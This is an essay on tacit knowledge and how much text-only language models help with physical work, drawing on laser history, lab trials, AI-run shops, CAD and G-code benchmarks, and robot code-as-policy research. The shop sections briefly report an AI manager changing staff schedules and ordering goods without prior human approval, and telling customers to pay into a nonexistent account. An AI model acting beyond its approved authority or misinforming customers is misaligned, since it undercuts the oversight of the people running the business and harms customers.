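In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, and found that written advice repeatedly failed them. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. Anyone who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed people at five laboratories in North America.

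Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed.

Authors withheld some of the missing information. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But authors also left out details that they didn't know were important. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of the wire connecting the laser's top electrode to a large capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. If this wire was too long, its inductance, a resistance to changes in current, stopped the laser from working. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart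 to put them, so people working from the diagram left the heavy capacitor on the bench. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode.

Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that it had to be very precise. Another laboratory couldn't machine the electrodes and, by Collins's estimate, wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, a British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

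Collins did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. The technology was new, and its inventors didn't fully understand it. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American laboratory still began by phoning the authors to check the measurements. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case in which Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

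Knowing how long the wire should be and knowing how to ride a bicycle are different kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separated knowledge that people could write down but haven't from knowledge that depends on the body. The wire's length is the first kind, since one sentence can convey it once somebody has noticed that it matters. Bodily knowledge includes the skill that Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, describe as "needed to build or manipulate the experimental equipment".

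A language model may help with unwritten facts more than a paper can, because people can ask it questions. If a physicist described a laser that wouldn't work, a model trained on texts about inductance might reply with a question about the length of the wire. But the model has only the information about this laser that the physicist thinks to mention or photograph, and it has no hands-on experience of getting one to work.

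### Talking about a trade and practising it

People can learn to talk about a trade without being able to practise it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Robert Evans called the ability to practise a trade "contributory expertise" and the ability to discuss it as practitioners do "interactional expertise". Collins used himself as an example: he had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he couldn't have run their experiments. In 2006, *Nature* reported a test in which he and one of these physicists answered the same written questions about the field. Nine other experts read the answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

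A language model seems well suited to a text-only test like this. But Collins and Evans thought that people gain interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners. They ranked knowledge gained only from reading the technical literature lower, for much the same reason that the laser papers failed. Collins went further in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), arguing that a computer could not become fully fluent in human language without taking part in human society. Language models have since become far more fluent than that argument would suggest, possibly because their training text includes a great deal of conversation between practitioners as well as technical papers.

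A model trained this way probably has something close to interactional expertise in many trades, with gaps where practitioners explain things mainly in person. It can also have contributory expertise in a trade whose product is text, such as programming, because it practises the trade when it writes working software. Explaining how to cut a joint, however well, isn't practising carpentry.

If this is right, a model should help people most when the hard part of a task is written work and least when the hard part depends on hands and eyes. Two experiments from the summer of 2025 allow a rough comparison.

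### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment with eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of whom knew much about robots. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude, and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The teams started with the manufacturer's controller, then had to write a program for steering the robot from a computer, and finally one that let the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. Claude can accept images, but it contributed text, including much of the program code.

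The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its robot could eventually find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but neither team's robot could fetch it without human control.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method. It still had no connection at lunchtime, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. One member then spent much of the day trying to get data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

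The team without Claude was faster at some things. Once it had a video connection, it wrote its steering program and worked out how to track the robot's position sooner than the other team. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Its steering program, however, showed live video, while the team without Claude had to steer by occasional still pictures. At one point the team with Claude had a solution for tracking the robot that was correct except for flipped coordinates. Instead of flipping them back, it switched to a different approach, which failed.

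People still had to notice what was happening in the room. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds without checking the distance to the other team's table, which was less than five metres away. The program did what the team had asked, and the robot headed straight for the other team until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

Project Fetch tested both Claude's advice and its programming, since people chose what to try but Claude wrote much of the software. It supports the idea that models help a lot with the written part of physical work, but there were only two teams, so one unusually good or bad programmer could have changed the result. The participants also used Claude daily at work, and those without it found its absence strange, so Anthropic expects a smaller difference between teams less used to AI. The company has since run a second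 phase.

### Beginners in a laboratory

A much larger trial tested advice on work that depends more on manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks. Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No one taught the participants how to do the tasks, but they could try each one as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

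The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. In the task with the clearest difference, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. This estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

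So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller, useful one.

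The comparison was also a hard one for the models, because both groups could use textbooks, forum posts and videos, and the trial measured what a model adds to those. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey hand technique and the look of healthy cells better than text can. The models could accept pictures, but 40 per cent of the people with access to the models never uploaded any.

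The models often gave incorrect specifications in a task that depended on exact ones, and the beginners would have had trouble noticing. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. This may help explain why models can beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and still do little for beginners, who are less able than experts to reject a bad answer and ask a better question. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and by the end of the trial the AI group considered the models less helpful than it had in the second week.

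The trial is also evidence that tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier. The researchers had expected the task with the clearest difference to be hard without a teacher, because people usually learn its techniques in person. Yet more than half the internet group managed it with videos, written instructions and repeated practice. Unlike readers of the early laser papers, they were learning a well-understood technique that other people had filmed.

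The two experiments fit the prediction that models help more with written work than with manual work, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it. Anthropic's participants were technical staff and experienced Claude users, while most of the laboratory participants were undergraduates. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and its researchers expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve.

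### AI managers with human staff

Before Luna began running Andon Market, where it hires people to do the physical work, the language model Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. In this project, called Project Vend, Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. According to Anthropic's report on the first month, Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 1 April it told people that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

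Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) calls the agents the company was running in shops like this "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". They used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

The company then gave Luna a budget of $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). After about four months, it had sold 800 products for around $25,000, while the AI alone had cost about $26,000. Roughly $62,000 of the budget was left, according to figures from *Der Spiegel* that Schäfer relays in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

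Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). *On Running a Real Business* includes the agent's account of ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing the staff's schedules without prior human approval. Andon Labs still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

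The staff make decisions as well as move things. Schäfer reports that Luna planned to have customers phone it for prices instead of using price tags. The employees tagged the goods anyway, though Luna still set the prices. In an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a clerk named Felix said it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He also calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

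Luna was too slow to deal with an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. For months it gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training. Stan reports that people at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer, partly so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

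The company's café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Its manager, Mona, is an agent based on Google's Gemini that started with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once, because Mona lost track of earlier orders when they no longer fit within it.

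In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. It hadn't recovered by November 2026. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Most of these failures have little to do with the agents' text-only output. Forgetting a policy, overpricing a book or ordering too many gloves would be just as damaging if the agents had robotic arms. It is also hard to say how badly the agents did, because Andon Labs did not give a human manager the same premises and budget, and new shops run by people often lose money too.

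The shops also provide little evidence about directing in the strict sense, where the agent decides each step, because Luna mostly sets tasks and leaves the staff to work out how to do them. The staff also quietly correct some of its mistakes. In photographs of the shop, Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asks Felix to remove it. Felix knows what it is and can leave it alone, whereas a machine that supplied only movement would try to pull it up.

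## Designs and instructions for making physical things

Text that goes straight from a language model to a machine, without a clerk like Felix in between, has to be exact. Engineers wrote this kind of text long before language models existed.

### From a written request to a bracket

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs let engineers build a part on screen, usually with a mouse. In programmatic CAD, as *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) explains, the engineer describes the part in code instead, which suits language models because they handle code best. The small model that Pedersen trained for this purpose in *cad0* (2026) turns a request for an L-bracket measuring 50 by 30 by 3 mm into four lines of code. The first makes a flat plate, the second makes an upright one, the third slides the upright plate 47 mm to the end of the flat one, and the fourth joins the two.

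Machine tools run on another kind of text, G-code, which lists the cutter's movements. For electronics, engineers write a netlist, which names each component and the points it connects. For example, the line "R1 in out 330" puts a 330-ohm resistor between two points called "in" and "out". Like the circuit diagrams that misled the laser builders, a netlist doesn't show how long the wires should be. Assembly instructions are usually the least exact of these texts, because the reader is normally a person who can work out what "attach the side panel" means.

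Suppose someone asks for an aluminium bracket 60 mm long, 30 mm wide and 5 mm thick, with two 6 mm holes 40 mm apart. The request doesn't give the position of the holes on the plate or whether they go all the way through. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) describes a system that looks for such gaps and fills them before it writes any code. If the holes go through and sit centrally on the plate, the script could look like this in CadQuery, a CAD library for the programming language Python:

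```
import cadquery as cq
bracket = (cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(60, 30, 5)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .pushPoints([(-20, 0), (20, 0)])
    .hole(6))
```

The script measures from the centre of the plate, so it places each hole 20 mm from the centre, which is 10 mm from a short edge. Software can run the script and check the result, such as the volume, which should be about 8,717 cubic millimetres.

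Suppose also that the workshop has already cut the plate to size, and that the machine measures from one corner of the plate's upper surface. After a few lines that set the units and start the drill turning, the G-code for the first hole is:

```
G0 X10 Y15 Z5
G1 Z-7 F200
G0 Z5
```

The first line moves the drill quickly to a point 5 mm above the centre of the hole. The second pushes it down at 200 mm a minute until the tip is 7 mm below the surface. This is 2 mm past the bottom of the 5 mm plate, because the drill's pointed end is nearly 2 mm long and its full width has to pass through. The third line pulls the drill out. The second hole needs the same three lines, with X50 in place of X10.

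*Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 wrote more correct G-code than GPT-3.5, but only for simple operations such as drilling, and with a lot of help from the user. Even when the program is perfect, someone in the workshop still has a lot of work to do.

| Step | Is text enough? | What someone has to measure, clamp or adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the dimensions | Only if the request is complete | Measure the thing the bracket has to fit |
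| Write the CAD script | Yes | Nothing |
| Write the G-code | Yes, once the metal, drill and machine are known | Nothing |
| Hold the plate | No | Clamp it level and leave space below the holes |
| Set the starting point | No | Find the plate's corner and measure how far the drill sticks out |
| Drill | Yes, if the setup is right | Stop or slow the drill if it squeals or clogs |
| Finish | No | File off the sharp edges and measure the holes |

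Small setup errors have different effects. If the operator sets the corner half a millimetre off, both holes move by half a millimetre but stay 40 mm apart, so the bracket may still work. If the plate is one degree askew, the screws will fit but the bracket will hang crooked. If the drill sticks out 3 mm less than the machine's settings assume, the holes won't go through. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) warns that a program that is right for the part can still cause a collision if someone has changed the clamps or used metal of a different size.

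### Tests of design ability

A bracket is one of the easiest mechanical parts to design. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on 100 harder tasks, in which they wrote scripts to build parts in FreeCAD, a free design program. The agents worked from a written description in 60 tasks and from an engineering drawing in the other 40.

The scoring is strict. One score, *g*, measures how closely the shape matches a reference model, and another, *s*, measures how many of the specified dimensions are right. For a single part, the two combine as

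score = 2*gs* / (*g* + *s*)

so a part with a zero on either measure gets nothing. If our bracket lacked one of its holes, its volume would be 1.6 per cent too large, and it would lose all the credit for volume, which runs out at an error of 1 per cent. Ten wrong dimensions reduce *s* to zero, however many the part has.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall average, 61 per cent. It scored 85 per cent on the drawings, up from 63 for its predecessor, Opus 5. The best scores on the written tasks were much lower, at 55 per cent for making a new part and 44 per cent for making a part and then a modified version of it. The drawing and written tasks used different parts, so the scores don't show which kind of input is easier for language models.

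Only 15 tasks had a perfect score from any system, so an average of 61 per cent doesn't mean that 61 per cent of the parts were right. One task described a plate with 18 openings and 86 dimensions. Claude Fable 5.1 got it almost exactly right, while Opus 5.5 got 12 dimensions wrong in one attempt and scored zero. Some low scores may be unfair, because a correct shape can lose marks if the system built it from different faces than the reference. Chen and colleagues note that a high score doesn't guarantee that anyone could manufacture the part.

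Models show similar weaknesses on other tests. *BenchCAD* (2026) contains 17,900 CAD programs for 106 families of industrial parts, such as gears and springs. Zhang (2026), in a summary of the project also titled *BenchCAD*, reports that models get the outlines roughly right but the internal structure wrong. Changing existing designs is a large part of a designer's work. McCarthy and Perrett (2026) of Autodesk, a CAD software company, found that frontier models were improving at this but were still far below human designers.

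A part can also have the right shape and still not work. In *LMBuild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the name and a picture of an object, such as a wheelchair, and asked them to design it from parts, specifying the joints, materials and order of assembly. The leading models scored above 80 out of 100 on whether the parts connected without overlapping and the object stood up. The best score on whether the object could be operated in a simulation was 22 in the paper's table of results, although the paper's text gives the best scores as mid-30s.

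Telling the models what the object had to do raised this last score by 12 points on average. Letting them inspect and revise their work over three rounds improved results by only about 2 per cent overall. The models were therefore better at meeting a stated requirement than at working out an unstated one, such as that a wheelchair's front wheels have to swivel. People rarely state such requirements when they ask for something, because they take them for granted.

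### Bridges and rockets in simulation

Designers of machines need to know what happens when the parts start to move. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BuildArena*, tested this in Besiege, a computer game in which players build machines from standard blocks. The models couldn't see the game. They sent written commands to add or move a block, and the software replied with a written description of the result or an explanation of why the command was impossible. Each model tried each task 64 times. GPT-5 did best by a wide margin, with these success rates:

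| GPT-5's task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 78.1% | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Bridge | 85.9% | 59.4% | 10.9% |
| Rocket | 95.3% | 10.9% | 17.2% |

The bridges had to cross wider gaps at each level. The easy rocket task required only an engine that could lift its own weight, while the others required a whole aircraft. These results show how quickly success falls as a design gets larger and more of its parts have to line up. They don't show that GPT-5 could design a real bridge, since the game supplies ready-made blocks and uses water cannons to power its rockets.

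Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, used the same game and looked more closely at the failures. Models often described a sensible mechanism and then wrote a program that didn't build it, because a wheel faced the wrong way or a support was missing. They did much better when they could attach each new block to a particular face of an earlier one than when they had to give its coordinates. Attaching parts this way would probably help systems that design furniture too, because it would prevent errors such as a tabletop floating above its legs. Detailed feedback, such as which part broke, helped more than a score alone.

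*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) used a far more realistic simulator, whose predictions of peak altitude had come within 2 per cent of real flights. The models received a written list of motors and materials and replied with the rocket's specifications as text, from fin thickness to parachute size. In one task, the rocket had to reach 3,048 metres. Half the score depended on altitude, and the rest on the rocket's strength, sideways drift, landing speed and cost. One person with several years' experience of university rocket competitions did the same tasks, with ten attempts at each.

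Claude 3.7's first design scored 63 out of 100, compared with 44 for the human expert. But the expert improved faster and reached 76.6 by the fifth attempt, while Claude levelled off at 75.7 even with 30 attempts. The gap was larger in the second task, landing close to a distant target, where the expert reached 91.6 and the best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 71.8.

Simonds then trained a much smaller text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, by reinforcement learning, with the simulator's scores as feedback. After training, it scored 80.0 on the altitude task and 95.6 on the landing task, where its best rocket came down 12 metres from the target. It beat the expert on both, but the comparison is uneven because training took about 3,000 simulated flights and the expert had ten. The study had only one expert, and nobody built the winning rockets. Still, it shows that a model without sight or hands can become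 good at a design task if software can easily score thousands of attempts.

### A small brass part

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines, tested models on work that is harder to score. The task was to write a plan for making a small brass part on a milling machine and a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool. Most machinists would consider the job routine. The models could receive images as well as text, but they only had to produce a written plan.

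Most of the models failed before the planning began because they misread the picture. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI overlooked holes and flat areas cut into the round surface, or described holes that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, so its plans were the only ones worth examining for other mistakes.

One mistake concerned workholding, the way a machinist grips a part during cutting. Gemini's plan was to clamp one end of the part in a block, cut some features, and then turn the block to drill a hole at the clamped end, but the block would still have covered the spot to be drilled.

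Gemini also did not account for how easily the part would bend. The part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, and machinists take special care when this ratio is above three. A thin rod bends away from the cutting tool or vibrates against it (chatter), and both spoil the surface and the dimensions. When asked about chatter, Gemini suggested supporting the free end with a tailstock. This is the usual textbook answer, but pressing on the end of such a thin brass rod can make it bow. Karvonen would start with a bar about 19 mm thick and cut it down to the final 5 mm or so in one deep pass, so that thick metal supports the part close to the tool. Machinists learn this method from mentors, and it contradicts the standard advice to take several light cuts.

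This test used one part and one judge, and the models are now old. Karvonen has since tried the same part on 2026 models, up to Claude Fable 5, though stronger models have come out since then. The 2026 models were somewhat better at reading the picture but showed little or no progress in spatial or mechanical reasoning. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Preview found the flat areas on opposite sides but proposed drilling a hole into the end of the part instead of through the side.

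A separate test had more favourable results. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer named Andy asked models from early 2026 to plan how to make two parts on a lathe from engineering drawings, and checked each plan on 30 to 50 points. The models usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the permitted size range. Every model also avoided the trap of using a metal bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm to grip.

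A single serious error can ruin a part, and no model produced a fully working plan for the harder one. The models confused dimensions or forgot to support the end of the bar, although they had remembered to in other attempts. Asking them to review their own plans didn't raise their scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

### What software can check and what people have written down

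By November 2026, frontier models could write G-code for much more complicated parts than the bracket. *MillBill* (2026) tested them on 100 parts that designers had shared online. The models received the shapes as files and wrote the cutting programs, often by first writing Python code to calculate the movements. A simulator simulated the cutting and measured how much of each surface was within 0.1 mm of the design. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0 per cent.

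A high score doesn't rule out serious mistakes. If both holes in our bracket were a millimetre out of place, it would still score about 96 per cent, because the walls of the holes make up only about 4 per cent of its surface. The simulator also doesn't model clamps, bending or vibration, so a plan with an impossible grip and a badly bending rod could get full marks. Those two mistakes made Gemini's plans for the brass part useless. The high scores are good evidence that models can calculate where a cutter should go, but they give almost no evidence about whether models can work out how to hold a part steady.

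The same study shows how much ordinary software can contribute. Its system, MillBill, lets a language model choose tools and operations but leaves all the geometry to conventional programs. It reached 97.4 per cent with the language model and 97.0 per cent without it. The model it used, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 7.9 per cent when it had to write the G-code alone, which is worse than leaving the metal uncut.

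Software that can score a design lets people find faults before cutting any metal, and it lets a model learn from its attempts, as the rocket designer did. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) uses simulators from different engineering fields to judge whether a design works, so a plausible explanation isn't enough. But a simulator doesn't guarantee success. According to Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, agents using some of the strongest models of March 2026 failed the hard tasks in a simulated building test, possibly because they explored too few options.

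Much physical work can't be scored quickly. Karvonen gives the example of badly applied waterproofing, which may not cause rot until years later. Learning by trial and error on real machines is slow and can be expensive. Karvonen's early mistakes caused thousands of dollars in damage.

The other difference is whether anyone has written down the necessary knowledge. Textbooks cover the physics of rockets and recommended cutting speeds, which the models readily supplied for the brass part. The trick of starting with a much thicker bar could be written in a sentence, but machinists mostly pass it on in person. Some of their skill is tacit and would be harder to record.

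More of the knowledge needed to make physical things may exist as text than models have been trained on. Andy suspects that the world's machine shops have a huge number of drawings on their hard drives, along with the G-code machinists used to make the parts. A model trained on these files could learn which cuts machinists chose for a thin brass rod. It would learn less about how they clamped the rod, because G-code specifies the cutter's path but usually not the clamping.

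## Writing the programs that run robots

A G-code program works because somebody has clamped the plate where the machine expects it. But cups on a table are rarely where they were yesterday, so the program for a robot that tidies the table has to find things before moving them. Language models can write this kind of program too. Roboticists call the method code as policy, because the program serves as the robot's policy, which turns sensor readings into movements.

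### From an instruction to a revised program

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a camera above it, and someone types "put the red cube on the green cube". The language model receives this sentence and a list of functions, which are named commands that engineers wrote earlier, with a short description of each. Some functions handle perception, such as finding an object in the camera image and returning its position. Others handle movement. The model replies with a program:

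```
red = find("red cube")
green = find("green cube")
grasp(red)
move_above(green)
open_gripper()
```

The robot's software runs the program line by line. Suppose the fingers close just beside the red cube. The software then stops and reports "gripper closed to 0 mm, nothing held". The model receives this message and writes a new version:

```
green = find("green cube")
held = no
repeat up to 3 times, until held:
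    open_gripper()
    grasp(find("red cube"))
    held = (gripper_width() > 0)
if held:
    move_above(green)
    open_gripper()
```

The new program makes the robot look for the red cube again before each attempt, since the fingers may have moved it. The robot goes to the green cube only if something is keeping its fingers apart.

The example contains two feedback loops that run at very different speeds. The program checks the gripper within a fraction of a second, without calling the model. The model receives the results only after the program stops, and then takes seconds or minutes to write another program.

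*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a revision from a simulated robot. A model's program had asked a grip-planning function where to grasp a red cube. The function returned a point about 10 cm from the robot's base, although the cube was about 70 cm away. The model noticed the mismatch from the printed numbers, without needing a picture. Its next program ignored any suggested grip within 20 cm of the base and used the cube's position instead.

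These programs are short because the functions they call do so much. In our example, `find` would normally contain a neural network that recognises objects, and `grasp` would contain software that works out how to bend each joint.

### Choosing skills, writing programs and writing rewards

Three projects from 2022 and 2023 used a language model's text in different ways. In SayCan, which Google researchers presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), the model helped choose among a fixed set of skills the robot had already learned, and it wrote no code. Each skill had a name in plain English. The model estimated how well each name fitted as the next step towards the request, and separate software estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the robot's present situation. The system combined the two estimates to choose a skill.

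Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.4 and "pick up the mop" a score of 0.5. If there is a sponge within reach but no mop, the chance of success might be 0.8 for the sponge and 0.01 for the mop. Multiplying the scores gives 0.32 for the sponge and 0.005 for the mop, so the robot picks up the sponge. The language model worked only with text, so its scores could reflect what people use on spills but not what was in the room. Even so, the researchers found that switching to a better language model was enough to improve the robot's performance.

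SayCan could use only the skills on its list. *Code as Policies* (2022), also from Google, let the model write programs, which can repeat steps, test conditions and calculate positions. The researchers gave the model a few sample commands, each followed by a suitable program, and a new command. The model received only text, while object detectors processed the camera images and passed the results to the program. If the program used a function that didn't exist, the system prompted the model to write it.

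The models of 2022 were weak programmers. This trick of filling in missing functions also set a record on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but it solved only 39.8 per cent of them. Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* that the model also couldn't debug its code. Its programs could react to sensor readings while they ran, but the model got no feedback when a program failed.

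*Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to help train robots in simulation by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward function, a formula that awards points for good behaviour. For a walking robot, the formula might add points for forward speed, subtract a few for energy used and subtract many for falling over. A poor formula can teach the robot the wrong thing. If it rewards only speed, the robot may learn to hurl itself forwards.

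GPT-4 received a written description of the task and the code of the simulated world, then wrote several reward functions. The system trained a policy with each one and measured how well that policy did the task. GPT-4 then received a written summary of the best result and wrote another batch. Repetition was necessary because some of the first reward functions wouldn't run and others worked badly.

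The method can teach a skill without putting tacit knowledge into words. GPT-4 only had to write down what counts as doing well, and the policy learned the skill through practice.

| | What the language model received | What it contributed | What produced the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | The request and the names of the skills | A score for each skill | Skills the robot had already learned |
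| Code as Policies | A command and sample programs | A program | Functions that engineers had written |
| Eureka | A task description, the simulator's code and training results | A reward function | A policy that learned by trial and error |

All three models worked from text alone, though GPT-4 had presumably also learned from images. Other parts of each system handled perception and motor control.

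### How much the ready-made functions do

Early results with code as policy looked impressive partly because some of the functions were powerful. Fu and colleagues give the example of `stack_objs_in_order()`, which nearly completes a stacking task by itself. They therefore tested 12 models with functions that did progressively less. The seven simulated tasks included stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one robot arm to another. Each model tried each task 100 times with each set of functions.

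| Functions available | What the model still had to work out |
|---|---|
| Give the exact position of a named object, suggest a grip, move the hand | The order of the steps |
| The same, with positions estimated from camera images | Also what to do if an estimate is wrong |
| Outline an object in an image, propose many grips, calculate joint angles, with examples of use | Also how to turn an outline into a position and which grip to choose |
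| The same, without examples | Also how to use each function, from a short description |

When the models had only one chance to write a program, their average success fell at each step down the table. Seven of the researchers, all with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote programs with the same functions and succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time. No model matched them at the lowest level. However, the comparison favoured the researchers, because they could test and debug their programs first.

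Even the lowest level gave the models a lot of help. One neural network could outline any object they named, and another could propose ways to grip it. The results show that models depend on functions made by people, but they don't show how well models would perform without any.

Letting a model revise its program made up for much of the disadvantage of having weaker functions. Gemini 3 Pro did better with the weaker functions and several attempts than with the powerful ones and a single attempt. Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, which combined three models, up to six rounds of revision and a library of functions taken from the models' earlier programs. It succeeded in 68.3 per cent of trials using the weaker functions. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 24 per cent for CaP-Agent0 with a single round and without the other aids.

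CaP-Agent0's success rate varied widely between tasks. It succeeded at least 97 times out of 100 at lifting a cube, stacking two cubes and wiping up a spill, but only 20 times at the handover between two arms and never at fitting one part onto another. Fu and colleagues say that programs are still unreliable at jobs such as insertion and pouring, which require constant small corrections. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write code, says the general reason is that code consists of separate symbols, while a moving robot has to deal with continuous forces, slight errors in its camera settings and unpredictable contact between objects.

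Most models did better when they could read their program's printed output and error messages. Surprisingly, models that accept images did worse when they also received a camera picture after each attempt than they did with the text alone. The best results came when a separate vision model used the pictures to describe in words what had changed. Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely learn from code and pictures of robots together.

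Models that received no images also found ways to check their work. For example, a program could measure and print the heights of two cubes to show whether one was on top of the other. Limiting a model's input to text may therefore reduce performance only slightly in tasks like these, provided that another part of the system handles vision.

In the same study, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small text-only model for writing code, learned to write programs that stacked real cubes. Before training, one of its programs moved the arm to the green cube and opened the gripper without picking up the red one. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding programs that worked. Its success at stacking cubes with a real arm rose from 3 out of 25 attempts to 19 out of 25, close to the 21 achieved by a program that people wrote. The model learned from text and a score, and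 both its input and output were text. However, the task involved only two cubes, and the programs relied on functions that found the cubes and moved the arm.

### Practice in simulation

CaP-Agent0 can call on language models up to 66 times during a single attempt, which is slow and expensive. In RHO, a method developed by Elmaaroufi and colleagues, a coding agent instead develops the robot's software in advance. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results. It changes the software, tries it on a simulated robot and submits a new version. The system keeps any version that is the best at one task, even if it is mediocre overall, because a later version may build on it.

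After 200 rounds and about $2,800 in model fees, the best version succeeded in 490 of 700 attempts, or 70 per cent, on the same seven tasks. No language model was called to write or correct code while the robot was working. Coding agents limited to one working session, however long, produced software that succeeded 13 to 30 per cent of the time.

The software contained tricks that the agent had found by experiment. After each grasp, the software measured the gap between the gripper and the object and allowed for it when putting the object down. It also rejected any detected object whose size was implausible. Facts like these resemble the length of the wire in Collins's laser. A coding agent with a simulator can discover some of them for itself and record them as code.

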